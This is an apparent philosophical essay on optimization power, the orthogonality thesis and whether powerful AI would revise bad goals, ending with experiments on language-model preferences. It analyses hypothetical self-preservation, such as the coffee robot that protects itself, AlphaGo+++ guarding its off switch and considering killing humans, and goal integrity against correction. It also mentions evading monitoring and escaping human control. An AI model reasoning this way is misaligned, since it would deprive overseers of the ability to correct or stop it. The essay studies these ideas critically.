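Suppose there are 1,048,576 possible outcomes, and 1,024 of them are at least as good as the one the agent reached. Dividing the first number by the second gives 1,024, or 2 to the 10th power, so the agent has exerted 10 bits of optimization power. Someone picking outcomes at random would do as well about once in 1,024 tries. Each further bit halves the number of outcomes at least as good as the one reached, so reaching the single best outcome would take 20 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives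 a smaller example, in which an agent gets the second best of eight outcomes and so exerts 2 bits, since eight divided by two is four.

The formula can give absurd results if we can make up an agent's preferences. Thirty coin tosses have more than a billion possible outcomes. Whatever sequence comes up, someone could say that a mind wanted exactly that sequence and exerted 30 bits of optimization power to get it. Yudkowsky answers that we should attribute a goal to something only if this improves our predictions of its behavior by more than enough to offset the added complexity. If a coin always lands heads, for example, saying that it wants to land heads adds complexity without improving our predictions.

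The number of bits also doesn't show how the agent got its result. If only one of a safe's 1,024 combinations opens it, a thief who tries them all and a thief who works out the right one from scratches on the dial each exert 10 bits. One reader of Yudkowsky's post complained that the measure leaves out the number of attempts, and another asked how it differs from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely things. Yudkowsky replied that he does not equate intelligence with raw bits in any one domain. He defines it as "efficient cross-domain optimization", and by that definition the second thief would rate higher if she could do as well at other tasks. The raw figure may still matter more to the safe's owner, who loses the money either way.

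### Why neither formula can rank goals

Suppose a town has eight ways to use its steel. One machine ranks them by how many paperclips they produce, another by how many lives they save, and each machine gets its second choice. Both have exerted 2 bits of optimization power. Yudkowsky's formula doesn't include a way to rank the two rankings, so we can't use it to conclude that the second machine has the better goal.

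We could put our own ranking into the formula instead. If the first machine's choice is the worst of the eight for people, all eight outcomes are at least as good, so the ratio is eight divided by eight, or one, which gives 0 bits. But this measures how well the machine serves us, and would be a poor guide to how hard it would be to stop.

In Legg and Hutter's model, the environment determines what earns reward and how patient an agent should be. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 every turn, while another averages 0.2 for 80 turns of exploration and then earns 1 every turn. After 100 turns, the first has 90 and the second has 36. After 1,000 turns, the second is ahead by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter don't say which agent is better in general. They cap the total reward, which leaves each environment to determine how much early rewards count.

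An agent that questioned its goals could lose points. Some computable environment simulates a city and rewards the agent for every hospital it demolishes. An agent that recognized the reasons against this and refused would earn nothing there, so it would score slightly lower than an otherwise identical agent with no scruples. The measure therefore leaves out responsiveness to reasons for goals, and it also scores an agent that refuses to pursue a bad goal as if it were unable to achieve it.

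Armstrong relies on this separation when he defends the orthogonality thesis for ideal agents. AIXI, which gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, works with any reward signal, so maximum intelligence is compatible with any measurable goal. AIXI cannot exist in our world, but Armstrong imagines asking a similar agent to design one that can exist and would pursue the same goal as effectively as possible. If the designer could succeed, such an agent is possible, even though the designer isn't. This is a good argument if "intelligence" means optimization power, but it gives us no reason to think that the resulting agent would respond well to reasons for having a goal.

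### "Efficiency" and "superoptimizer"

Some writers have tried to avoid the word "intelligence" because it suggests more than they mean. Muehlhauser and Helm cite psychological research in which ordinary people associate intelligence with being careful, correct and less dishonest. Ideas of intelligence also vary between cultures, and in some of the research they cite, Chinese people include modesty. People like intelligence, so they tend to assume that anyone who has it has other good qualities too.

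Even AI researchers can make this assumption. J. Storrs Hall suggested that machines may be more moral than we are, citing lower crime rates among people with higher IQs. Muehlhauser and Helm reply that machine intelligence has little to do with IQ, or with the human minds and societies that might explain this pattern. For instance, people who do well at school may find it easier to get a good job and so have less reason to steal, but this wouldn't apply to a machine that doesn't need a salary.

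They therefore write "machine superoptimizer" instead of "machine superintelligence", which makes it clear that the machine is very good at achieving its goals, whatever they are. Its optimization power is no reason to expect it to be honest, to decide that it has made enough paperclips, or to listen to moral arguments. This is correct, but optimization power is no reason to expect the opposite either, because some other feature of the machine might make it honest.

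Armstrong prefers the word "efficiency", and in an earlier draft of his paper he shows how much the choice matters. It sounds plausible that all rational beings designed by humans would follow the same morality, or one of a few, but ridiculous that all "superefficient algorithms" designed by humans would accomplish the same task. He repeats an online commenter's question about how good at chess a computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry.

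The example shows that some of the appeal of the first claim comes from the word "rational". But the word "algorithm" also has an effect, because it makes people think of something like a chess computer. Armstrong is willing to regard humans as algorithms, and some humans feed the hungry. Both words can influence a reader who has no evidence about how the machine works, so neither intuition should count for much.

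### What steering the world demands

A machine can't steer well if it is badly wrong about where it is going. Suppose each coin in the coin game lands heads 90 percent of the time. Two heads will come up in 81 percent of rounds and exactly one head in 18 percent. A player who notices this and starts guessing two heads earns an average of 81 cents a round, while a player who keeps guessing one head earns 18 cents. Like the machine that was certain paperclips grow from wire, the second player may be perfectly coherent if he started out certain that the coins were fair, but he does badly because he ignores the evidence.

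To score well across a wide range of environments, an agent must be structurally rational and must also respond well to evidence. Evidence is a reason for belief, so such an agent must be substantively rational about a great many of its beliefs. People who describe the paperclip maximizer as merely coherent therefore underrate it.

Legg and Hutter come close to making this point themselves. They imagine that a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks, "Yes or no?" If the player says yes, he gets the note, except in the thirteenth round, when the questioner will shoot him for saying yes. By then an intelligent player will have learned to say yes every time, while a less intelligent one who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still call yes the most intelligent answer, given what the player knows. For much the same reason,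 it was not irrational for Lois to eat the contaminated fish when she had no evidence of salmonella. A single success or failure may be luck, which is why the measure averages over many environments.

But optimization power requires an agent to respond to evidence only when doing so helps it get results. Legg and Hutter describe a very complicated environment in which the agent receives the maximum reward whatever it does, so it could be wrong about everything there without losing any reward. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer can keep believing that Francis Bacon wrote *Hamlet*, as long as the mistake never reduces the number of paperclips it makes.

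| Possible fault in a machine | Ruled out by coherence? | Ruled out by great optimization power? | Ruled out by full response to reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is certain that paperclips grow from wire, despite a thousand failed harvests | No | Yes | Yes |
| It ignores good evidence about something that never affects its goal | No | No | Yes |
| It wants only paperclips for their own sake | No | No | Yes, if it has reasons to want something else |

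Only the last row matters for the argument about catastrophe. A machine with great optimization power will respond to reasons for and against its instrumental goals, such as getting steel, but the standard leaves out whether it responds to reasons for having its final goal.

Beliefs about ethics are a harder case. An ethics exam is an environment too, so an agent that did well in every environment would have to pass it. If there are correct answers and the examiner knows them, the agent must be able to work out which goals are worth having, at least when this earns it marks. It could still go back to making paperclips afterwards. Müller and Cannon could reasonably ask why an agent with this ability wouldn't apply it to its own goal. Neither formula helps to answer this, because both measure how well an agent achieves a goal it already has.

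### Definitions in use in 2025 and 2026

Most recent definitions of superintelligence use this standard or a comparison with human performance. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide intelligence into predicting the world and steering it. They define a superintelligence as a mind much better than any human at almost every prediction or steering problem. This definition is based on optimization power but explicitly includes responding to evidence. It doesn't include having reasons for the final goal, since a mind can steer skilfully towards a worthless goal.

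In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Like Bostrom's 2014 definition, it compares performance, and it doesn't specify whether judging which goals are worthwhile is a cognitive task. The signatories evidently did not think superintelligence would be safe by definition, since they wanted scientific consensus on its safety before anyone developed it.

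Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in the US Senate in September 2025. The bill defines artificial superintelligence, roughly, as AI that can work autonomously towards broad objectives for long periods, matches or exceeds humans in most domains, and has the potential to modify itself in ways that could get around human control. None of these conditions requires the AI to have a good goal. The first two concern optimization power and human-level performance. The third builds part of the danger into the definition, so a machine that was superb at everything else but could not modify itself might not count as superintelligent.

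The laboratories need something they can measure. In the OpenAI essay, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and suggested using perplexity to set the thresholds. A perplexity of 2 means that a model is, on average, as uncertain about the next fragment of text as if it had two equally likely options. Developers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. Pachocki regards training better predictors as the main source of the intelligence in modern AI, and the other methods as mostly ways of harnessing it. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems once loss had fallen to about 0.76.

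Prediction is only the part of optimization power that depends on response to evidence. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made a related objection on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), pointing out that loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches it, among other things, to solve problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, gives the figures for four OpenAI models. The index is Anthropic's own measure of overall capability.

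| Model | Loss (lower means better prediction) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but o1 is much more capable. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but is less capable, so a limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3. Kaplan also warns that developers could change their loss figures by adjusting how they train or test a model, and that a limit on loss would encourage them to use more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Loss is also hard to compare between companies, because each measures it on its own private code.

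Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool, and Anthropic plans to use several measures together. oaoage reports that these include overall capability, how much AI is speeding up AI research, and the ability to evade monitoring. The ability to evade monitoring is the closest to the kind of optimization power that worries writers on AI risk, because it concerns what a model can achieve while people are trying to control it.

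Both companies treat a model's goals as a separate problem. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI's behavior. A model that cared about people and a model that cared only about paperclips could have the same loss and capability index, so developers would have to rely on the monitoring to tell them apart.

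## Deciding whether a powerful optimizer would revise its goals

Developers could rely less on monitoring if machines tended to correct their own bad goals as they became more capable. Müller and Cannon think a generally intelligent machine might well outgrow a goal such as wanting only paperclips. Their main evidence is that people outgrow bad goals.

### How people change their goals

People often notice that two of their goals conflict, and they have to decide which matters more. They also question their goals on ethical grounds, and can imagine moral progress for themselves and for societies. Müller and Cannon add that people can even consider becoming someone with very different goals. Their example, from the philosopher L. A. Paul, is becoming a vampire, which is hard to assess in advance because the vampire would care about different things.

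They then imagine a person brought up to count grains of sand or make as many paperclips as possible. Such a person could think about this goal and give it up. Philosophers have tried to reason their way to better goals from ordinary observations, for example that people avoid pain (Bentham), aim for the good (Aristotle) or expect others to follow universal rules (Kant). Whether or not these attempts succeed, humans can clearly make them, so one would expect an intellect far greater than ours to be able to as well.

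Anyone who disagrees has to say what would stop the machine. Müller and Cannon list four possibilities:

1. It is unable to reflect on its goals.
2. It is able to, but doesn't.
3. It reflects on its goals but never revises them.
4. It reflects on its goals and revises them, but doesn't act on the new ones.

They reply that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. This proves that a general intelligence can do these things, but humans are only one kind of general intelligence, and another kind might not do them.

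People may also change their final goals less often than it seems. A man who gives up law to become a teacher may have wanted to be useful all along and decided that law was a poor way to do it. Unlike the paperclip maximizer, the person brought up to make paperclips has other wants, such as company and rest, and can judge the goal of making paperclips by them.

Dung suggests that the final goals of humans might be basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. Hunger strikers are a problem for this suggestion, since they still feel hungry but act on something they think more important. His safer reply is that humans and AI systems are very different, so goals might be independent of intelligence in machines even if they aren't in us.

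### Stepping outside the game

Müller and Cannon use "frame" to mean what an agent treats as relevant to its problem. They compare a foot soldier, whose frame hardly changes, with a general, whose frame changes all the time. If a bridge collapses, the road leading to it may no longer be worth defending, and the general has to notice this before she can work out what to do next. They quote Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote in 1979 that intelligence can "jump out of the task" it is performing and survey what it has done.

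Arguments about AI risk require machines that are more like the general. Stuart Russell says that a robot sent to fetch coffee will protect itself without being programmed to, because it will realize that it can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Müller and Cannon respond with the same question they asked about Omohundro's story of the chess computer, which is why a machine that can widen its frame that far would stop before questioning its goal.

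To press the point, they imagine AlphaGo+++, a massively improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. As they understand the argument for catastrophe, four thoughts are accessible to this machine:

- It could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent.
- It can't win if someone turns it off.
- The more it dominates the world, the better its chances.
- It should kill all humans, because this would improve its chances of winning.

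Ten other thoughts are supposed to be inaccessible to the machine, including that winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that the machine is responsible for its actions, that world domination would mean suppressing others, and that some things are more important than winning at Go. Neither bank robbery nor honour is part of Go, so it seems arbitrary to allow the machine to think about robbery but not honour.

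This is a good objection to the view that the machine couldn't understand the ten thoughts. But each of the four accessible thoughts could help the machine win. A machine that wants to win has a motive to think about bribery and electricity, but usually has no motive to consider wanting something else. Similarly, when the general gives up a battle to win the war, she changes her plan for the sake of a goal that she doesn't question.

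The distinction between questions that are useful to the machine and questions that aren't is not arbitrary, because the machine has a motive to think only about the useful ones. But thinking doesn't always require a motive. For example, a general who routinely asks what each attack is for may one day ask what the war is for, even if she would rather not.

### Learning ethics along with everything else

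Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, gives a different reason to expect very capable machines to be sensitive to ethics. There may be a "root connection" between learning to respond well to evidence and learning to respond well to ethical considerations, in which case removing one ability would damage the other. If engineers instead added ethical sensitivity to a finished intelligence, someone could presumably remove it without making the machine less intelligent.

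Railton finds some support in how children develop. By nine months, infants can work out other people's goals from what they do. Between twelve and sixteen months, they can relate means to goals, and later they learn that others can have different wants and false beliefs. A child needs this knowledge just to predict the adults she depends on. By three or four, children question rules from people in authority if they think the rules are unfair or cause inappropriate harm. Railton suggests that machines might pick up the ethical features of situations in a similar way, much as they learned the structure of language from examples without anyone programming in the grammar.

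Railton also mentions research on psychopaths, who have serious deficits in attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. As a result, they have trouble keeping to long-term plans, though people often imagine them as models of cold rationality.

Dung also reports an observation by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that very few great twentieth-century scientists supported the Nazis, although there were exceptions, such as Werner Heisenberg. This is weak evidence that intelligence brings moral insight, because many of the scientists who opposed the Nazis were Jewish and did not need unusual insight to see what was wrong with Nazism.

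Railton acknowledges that people with "Machiavellian" personalities can be quite intelligent by conventional measures and succeed for a long time by taking advantage of others. He replies that exploiting a community is different from building one that is good at gaining knowledge. Psychologists study this with trust games, in which players can do well by relying on one another but also profit from betrayal. Machiavellian players are more likely to choose the selfish strategy that economists call rational, but no known human community mostly plays that way. Self-driving cars would likewise learn to drive safely much faster if they shared their data than if each used its own to get ahead of the others.

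This is a reason to expect capable machines to cooperate, but they might cooperate only with one another. A million copies of a paperclip maximizer could share everything they learned, because they would all have the same goal. A single successful exploiter might also be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Railton describes two separate abilities that a machine would need in place of human empathy. It would have to model what is going on inside other people and give weight to their goals for their own sake. The machine would need only the first ability to predict people.

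If Railton is right, amoral superintelligence is unlikely. Dung points out that it could still be possible, so Railton's view would not refute the orthogonality thesis, although it would greatly weaken the argument for catastrophe. Dung thinks that to refute the thesis, critics must show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities. Railton comes closer to showing this than Müller and Cannon do, but the Machiavellians suggest that the connection between goals and abilities is loose even in humans.

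### Häggström's answers to the four possibilities

Häggström goes through the four ways a machine might fail to improve its goals. He rejects the first immediately because he counts ethics among the domains in which a superintelligence surpasses humans.

He also rejects the fourth, that the machine revises its goals but doesn't act on the new ones. On his view, a machine's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. If it announced a new goal of protecting forests but went on making paperclips, its goal would still be paperclips. This definition is too simple for people, since a smoker who lights up again may still have the goal of quitting, but it's reasonable for a machine when the worry is what it will do.

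The second possibility is that the machine never reflects on its goals. Häggström thinks it would constantly examine its instrumental goals, because choosing good ones is part of being intelligent. It's less clear whether the machine would examine its final goal. People examine their final goals more than other animals do, and "extrapolating wildly" from this suggests that a superintelligence would do so even more. He leaves the question open and says the answer may depend on how people design the machine.

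That leaves the third possibility, that the machine reflects on its final goal but doesn't revise it. Häggström thinks this would usually happen.

### How the current goal judges its replacement

Suppose something prompts the paperclip maximizer to wonder whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and since it hasn't changed its goal yet, the only standard it has is paperclips. With some invented numbers, its choice looks like this:

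| Choice | Paperclips made | Hectares of forest preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the paperclip goal | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Switch to preserving ecosystems | 1,000 | 50,000 |

Suppose a machine that cares only about paperclips could switch to caring about forest. Switching would result in 999,000 fewer paperclips. It would obviously be better for the forest, but the machine will care about forest only after it has switched, so it decides by its current goal and keeps it. This is an example of goal integrity, an agent's tendency to protect its final goal because changing it would usually serve that goal badly.

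Dung gives the example of wanting his football team to win. If he stopped wanting this, it would be bad for the team, because he might join the opposing side.

More intelligence doesn't weaken this reasoning, since a smarter machine would only estimate the loss of paperclips more accurately. But the reasoning applies only to changes the machine chooses. A programmer could change its goal, or the machine could change it by mistake while rewriting its own code, even if the new goal would lead to fewer paperclips.

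The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't look beyond paperclips and see that ecosystems matter more by some deeper standard. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal must always have been to make paperclips until something worthier came along and then pursue that, rather than to maximize paperclips.

This answer to Lindenfors protects the theory by redescribing the machine's original goal. If a machine makes paperclips for ten years and then devotes itself to forests, we can always say that its original goal included the forests, but nobody could have used that description to predict the change. To make a prediction, we would need to know whether a very intelligent machine can have a final goal that stays fixed. The answer depends on the assumption that it can, which is what the critics doubt, and Häggström admits that this is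 circular.

The million-paperclip calculation rests on the same assumption. It shows that a machine that judges everything by one fixed goal has a motive to keep that goal, but not that every powerful optimizer will be such a machine.

### When giving up the goal produces more paperclips

Goal integrity has an exception. Häggström imagines that an even more powerful AI, which wants to preserve ecosystems, kidnaps the paperclip maximizer and orders it to adopt the same goal. The stronger AI can read the maximizer's source code, so the maximizer can't fake compliance. The stronger AI will make and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximizer obeys, but will destroy the maximizer and every paperclip it finds if the maximizer refuses. The maximizer works out which choice leads to more paperclips and rewrites its goal.

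The optimizer doesn't need to find the offer very believable. Let *p* be the probability that the stronger AI will carry out both its promise and its threat. If the stronger AI does neither, suppose as before that keeping the goal yields a million paperclips and switching yields a thousand.

- Expected paperclips if it keeps its goal: (1 − *p*) × 1,000,000
- Expected paperclips if it switches: *p* × 10¹⁷ + (1 − *p*) × 1,000

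Switching is better as long as *p* is more than about one in a hundred billion.

Häggström notes that the result depends on how the machine makes decisions. It holds under the two classical theories: causal decision theory, in which an agent judges an action by what it would cause, and evidential decision theory, in which the agent judges it by what it would be evidence for. It seems not to hold under functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial approach developed partly to resist this kind of blackmail, because threatening an agent is pointless if everyone knows it will never give in.

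The maximizer now has a better goal, but it changed its goal to get more paperclips, not because anyone persuaded it that ecosystems matter. A machine could lose a good goal in the same way. If it wanted only to save as many lives as possible, a stronger machine could offer to save a billion people on condition that the first stopped caring about them, and the first would have to accept. The ability to revise a final goal therefore does not guarantee that the goal will improve.

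### Considering a thought and accepting it

Häggström also answers the complaint about AlphaGo+++. He says a superintelligence can consider all fourteen thoughts on the list, because humans can, but it might be too intelligent to accept some of them, as in his example of the green-cheese moon.

The supposedly inaccessible thoughts are not all alike, as two of them show when set beside one of the accessible thoughts.

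| Thought | Would the machine accept it? | Would this change what it does? |
|---|---|---|
| It can't win if someone turns it off | Yes | Yes, it would guard the switch |
| World domination would mean suppressing others, who might suffer | Yes, because this is an ordinary prediction | Only if their suffering affected its chances of winning |
| Some things are more important than winning at Go | Only if importance doesn't depend on the machine's own goal | Only if such a truth would move it |

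The second thought is on the wrong list, since a machine planning to dominate the world would have to expect to suppress people. The third raises the same difficulty as the claim that killing all humans has negative utility. Both depend on a standard other than winning at Go, and the machine would need some motive to follow it.

Häggström tries out some possible meanings of "negative utility". If it means more violations of the Ten Commandments, the machine could easily work out that killing everyone would lead to more of them, but it would probably reply "Yes, but so what", because it cares about Go and not about the commandments. It could say the same if "negative utility" meant less pleasure and more suffering in the world.

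He suggests that humans are more flexible about their goals because they are confused. People don't know exactly what they want, so they try one goal after another until one suits them, and other people easily influence them. The machine, by contrast, has a definite goal. The closest human comparison he can think of is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for his next heroin shot.

This example is odd because many addicts hate their craving and want to be rid of it. Someone can pursue a goal single-mindedly without a clear view of what is worth wanting. And if there are facts about which goals are worth having, being unsure about one's goals is no more a sign of confusion than being unsure about the weather.

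### Knowing what is right without caring

Dung grants that a superintelligence might be the best there is at saying what one ought to do and at writing ethics papers, but he argues that a machine that understands morality perfectly may still not care about it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues from the moral understanding of language models that we can't simply assume superintelligent agents would have a primitive grasp of morality, which Dung can also accept.

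Philosophers call a person like this an amoralist. An amoralist could be a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent ethical advice but feels no inclination to follow it. Psychopaths may be real examples.

A strong form of moral internalism seems to rule out amoralists, because it holds that anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it. Externalists think that someone could sincerely make this judgement and be completely unmoved. If the strong form of internalism is true, it seems that a superintelligence that knows what it morally ought to do must be motivated to do it.

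Dung replies that this misunderstands internalism, which is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Internalists don't usually deny that a professor could say all the right things and feel nothing. They deny only that she is really judging that she ought to act morally. She might be using "ought" in quotation marks, or might not be fully competent with moral words. So if a machine said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalists could say only that it had never made a genuine moral judgement. Dung writes that this "is not comforting", and denying that the machine had made such a judgement wouldn't change what it did.

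Many internalists hold the weaker view that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. They may also allow that other motives can outweigh the moral one. A machine could then have some motive not to kill people and still kill them to make paperclips.

Dung's reply works well if being moved to do something is part of sincerely judging that one ought to do it. The amoral professor then lacks a motive, and more intelligence wouldn't give her one. The reply works less well if she lacks some understanding that would motivate her, because a superintelligence should be good at acquiring understanding. Critics of the orthogonality thesis would have to defend an account of the second kind and explain what the professor has failed to understand.

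### What the critics need from moral truth

Häggström sets out the conditions under which a superintelligence with a bad goal would be bound to give it up.

- There are objective moral truths. This is moral realism.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them. Häggström calls this moral cognitivism, though other philosophers, including Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, use that name for the view that moral judgements can be true or false.
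- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them acts on them. This is a very strong form of internalism, since it requires the agent to act and not just to feel motivated.

Häggström calls the combination of these three conditions the Moral Realism Tall Order. If all three hold, he expects the maximizer to abandon paperclips, but two of the three are not enough. For example, Worsnip's view that gross immorality is a failure to respond to reasons does not imply that intelligent agents will respond to reasons.

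A 2020 survey of professional philosophers gives some idea of how many accept the first and third conditions. Dung reports the answers of metaethicists, who study the nature of morality.

| View | Metaethicists who accept it or lean towards it |
|---|---|
| Moral realism | 65.35% |
| Moral anti-realism | 25.88% |
| Moral internalism | 41.18% |
| Moral externalism | 44.80% |

Philosophers as a whole are also split on motivation. According to PhilPeople's *Moral motivation*, 41.01 percent of the 1,429 respondents to that question favoured internalism and 39.33 percent externalism. In a comparison with a similar survey from 2009, support fell from about 35 to 30 percent for internalism and rose from about 30 to 33 percent for externalism.

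These figures don't show how many metaethicists accept both realism and internalism. The overlap must be between about 7 percent (65.35 + 41.18 − 100) and 41 percent. If answers to the two questions were independent, it would be about 27 percent (0.6535 × 0.4118). Dung thinks realists are especially likely to be externalists, in which case the true figure is probably lower.

The number who accept what the critics need must be even smaller, since an internalist can think that moral motives often lose to stronger ones. The survey shows that the critics are relying on a combination of views that most specialists seem not to hold, though a survey can't establish which view is true.

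Häggström thinks we should give the Tall Order some probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has a 20 percent chance of being true, and that the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if it is false and zero if true. The overall risk is then 0.8 × 10 percent, or 8 percent. The possibility that superintelligence is bound to be moral reduces the risk, but someone would have to be almost certain of it to stop worrying.

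### Two ways to repair the argument

Müller and Cannon object that the argument for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses, and they consider two assumptions that might answer this objection. One is a kind of relativism that holds that any goal is as good as any other. If that were true, even a generally intelligent machine could not find a better goal by reflection, because no goal would be better. People who believe they are reflecting on their final goals would also be wrong to believe so.

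Müller and Cannon think this assumption would be awkward for someone worried about extinction to hold. Such a person could say only that extinction is bad by their own ethics, and could not even discuss the matter with someone whose ethics welcomed it. Müller and Cannon would expect anyone relying on the assumption to state and defend it, but they find that nobody has.

Häggström calls this a "pretty bad straw man". He is highly sceptical of moral realism but discusses the pros and cons of ethical positions almost every day. He also cites the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who thinks that calling oneself a moral realist is often little more than thumping the table, yet is just as certain as the realists that it's wrong to stomp on babies. Two people can have a useful ethical argument by appealing to things they both care about. Parents who disagree about whether their daughter should walk to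 school alone don't first need to settle whether morality is objective.

The argument also doesn't need relativism. It needs only the possibility that a machine could have a terrible goal and be unmoved by the reasons against it. An externalist moral realist can accept this and still think people are more valuable than paperclips.

The other repair is to assume that a machine could have moral insight without moral motivation. Müller and Cannon compare this to weakness of will, as when someone knows that she should apologize but can't bring herself to. They raise three questions:

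- Is moral insight possible without moral motivation?
- Is superintelligent AI possible without motivation?
- Would superintelligent AI without motivation be an existential risk?

They add that an argument repaired in this way would no longer need the orthogonality thesis.

Only the first question is a problem for this repair. The other two are about a machine with no motivation at all, while the paperclip maximizer lacks only moral motivation. The maximizer also isn't much like the woman who can't bring herself to apologize, because she wants to do the right thing and it doesn't. The orthogonality thesis is still needed, since a machine that knows what is right and still wants only paperclips is an example of great intelligence combined with a bad final goal.

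This is the better of the two repairs because it doesn't require rejecting moral truth. But its defenders have to show that moral insight won't always produce a strong enough motive to act on it. In a note that Müller and Cannon quote, Bostrom writes that the thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view that beliefs alone can never motivate. He is right, because a machine whose moral beliefs gave it a weak motive could still have a stronger desire for paperclips.

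### Where reflection might end

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and Armstrong defends it without trying to show that a machine's goal is free to vary as its intelligence does. So even if the thesis is true, a machine might start with the goal of making paperclips and acquire a different goal as it became more intelligent.

Häggström, following a suggestion by Armstrong, pictures a machine's changing goal as a path through the space of all possible goals. If orthogonality is right, the path could stop at almost any goal. If the Moral Realism Tall Order is right, every path leads to the one morally correct goal. But there might also be several goals where paths stop, or a path might never stop.

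A simple model shows why this matters. It represents a machine's goal as a number from 0, where the machine cares only about paperclips, to 1, where it cares only about human welfare. The number may change each time the machine reflects. The table shows the number for two machines, which start at 0.4 and 0.6, over three rounds of reflection.

| Effect of reflection | Starting at 0.4 | Starting at 0.6 |
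|---|---|---|
| The number stays the same | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 |
| The number moves halfway to 1 | 0.7, 0.85, 0.925 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 |
| The number moves halfway to 1 if it is above 0.5, and halfway to 0 if it is below | 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 |

In the top row, both machines keep the goals they started with. In the middle row, reflection makes both of them care more about people, as Müller and Cannon hope. In the bottom row, both machines also reflect and revise their goals, but one ends up caring about almost nothing except paperclips. It might have noticed a conflict between its two concerns and settled it in favour of the stronger one.

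If real machines resembled the bottom row, Müller and Cannon would be right that a superintelligence would revise its goals, but it could still cause a catastrophe. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* would also be right that intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goal. Designers would have to start a machine on the right side of the dividing line, though not with exactly the right goal, and machines that started at 0.49 and 0.51 would be hard to tell apart. Häggström thinks the main task in aligning AI would then be to find out which end points are good and start the machine where it will reach one.

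If superintelligences ended up with different goals, that would not necessarily count against moral realism. Hassan calls a moral disagreement fundamental if it would persist among people who were rational, willing to learn from new evidence and fully informed about everything except morality. Many philosophers have argued that moral realism is false if such disagreements exist. But two superintelligences could pursue different goals without disagreeing about morality, since both might know that killing people for steel is wrong while only one cared.

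The same difficulty comes up for humans. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay about whether humanity will achieve a mostly great future, considers whether most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and be significantly motivated to pursue it. It treats a less demanding route to that future as more likely. On that route, only some people reach the right view, or people are only partly motivated by it, and they get most of what matters through trade or compromise.

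People might find it harder to compromise with a superintelligence. Häggström's stronger AI had a mountain of paperclips to offer and could carry out its threat, so it could get the maximizer to change its goal. If a machine had already escaped human control, people might have nothing to offer it that it couldn't take.

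## Checking the claims against present AI systems

Researchers can test whether capability, coherence and responsiveness to reasons are correlated in existing AI systems, though they cannot yet observe a superintelligence reflecting on its goals. Nearly all the recent tests use language models, which developers first train to predict text (pretraining) and then to follow instructions, solve problems and refuse harmful requests (post-training).

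### Whether preferences become more consistent

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500. One outcome was receiving a pet parrot, and another was AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question several times and in both orders, because the order can affect the answer.

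They then looked for utilities that would predict each model's choices. They let the utility of an outcome vary around an average, since a model doesn't always give the same answer:

P(choosing x over y) = Φ((average for x − average for y) / √(variance of x + variance of y))

Φ uses the normal bell curve to turn the fraction into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the fraction is 1 and the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time. When no set of utilities predicts a model's choices well, its preferences don't form a consistent ranking.

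More capable models had more consistent preferences. When the researchers sampled three outcomes at a time, the chance of finding preferences that ran in a circle, like the collector's, fell below 1 percent for the largest models. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility.

Some of these consistent preferences were terrible. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were less favourable to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. This resembles goal integrity, though Mazeika and colleagues point out that the result doesn't show models actively resisting changes to their values.

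The method makes models look somewhat more coherent than they are. A model that always answered "A" would be scored as indifferent between all outcomes, because the researchers average over both orders of the options. The method also has no answer for outcomes that are incomparable, as the egg and the album might be for Thornley's woman. And it measures stated preferences, which may not match what a model does when it has a task to finish.

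### Why failures can still be erratic

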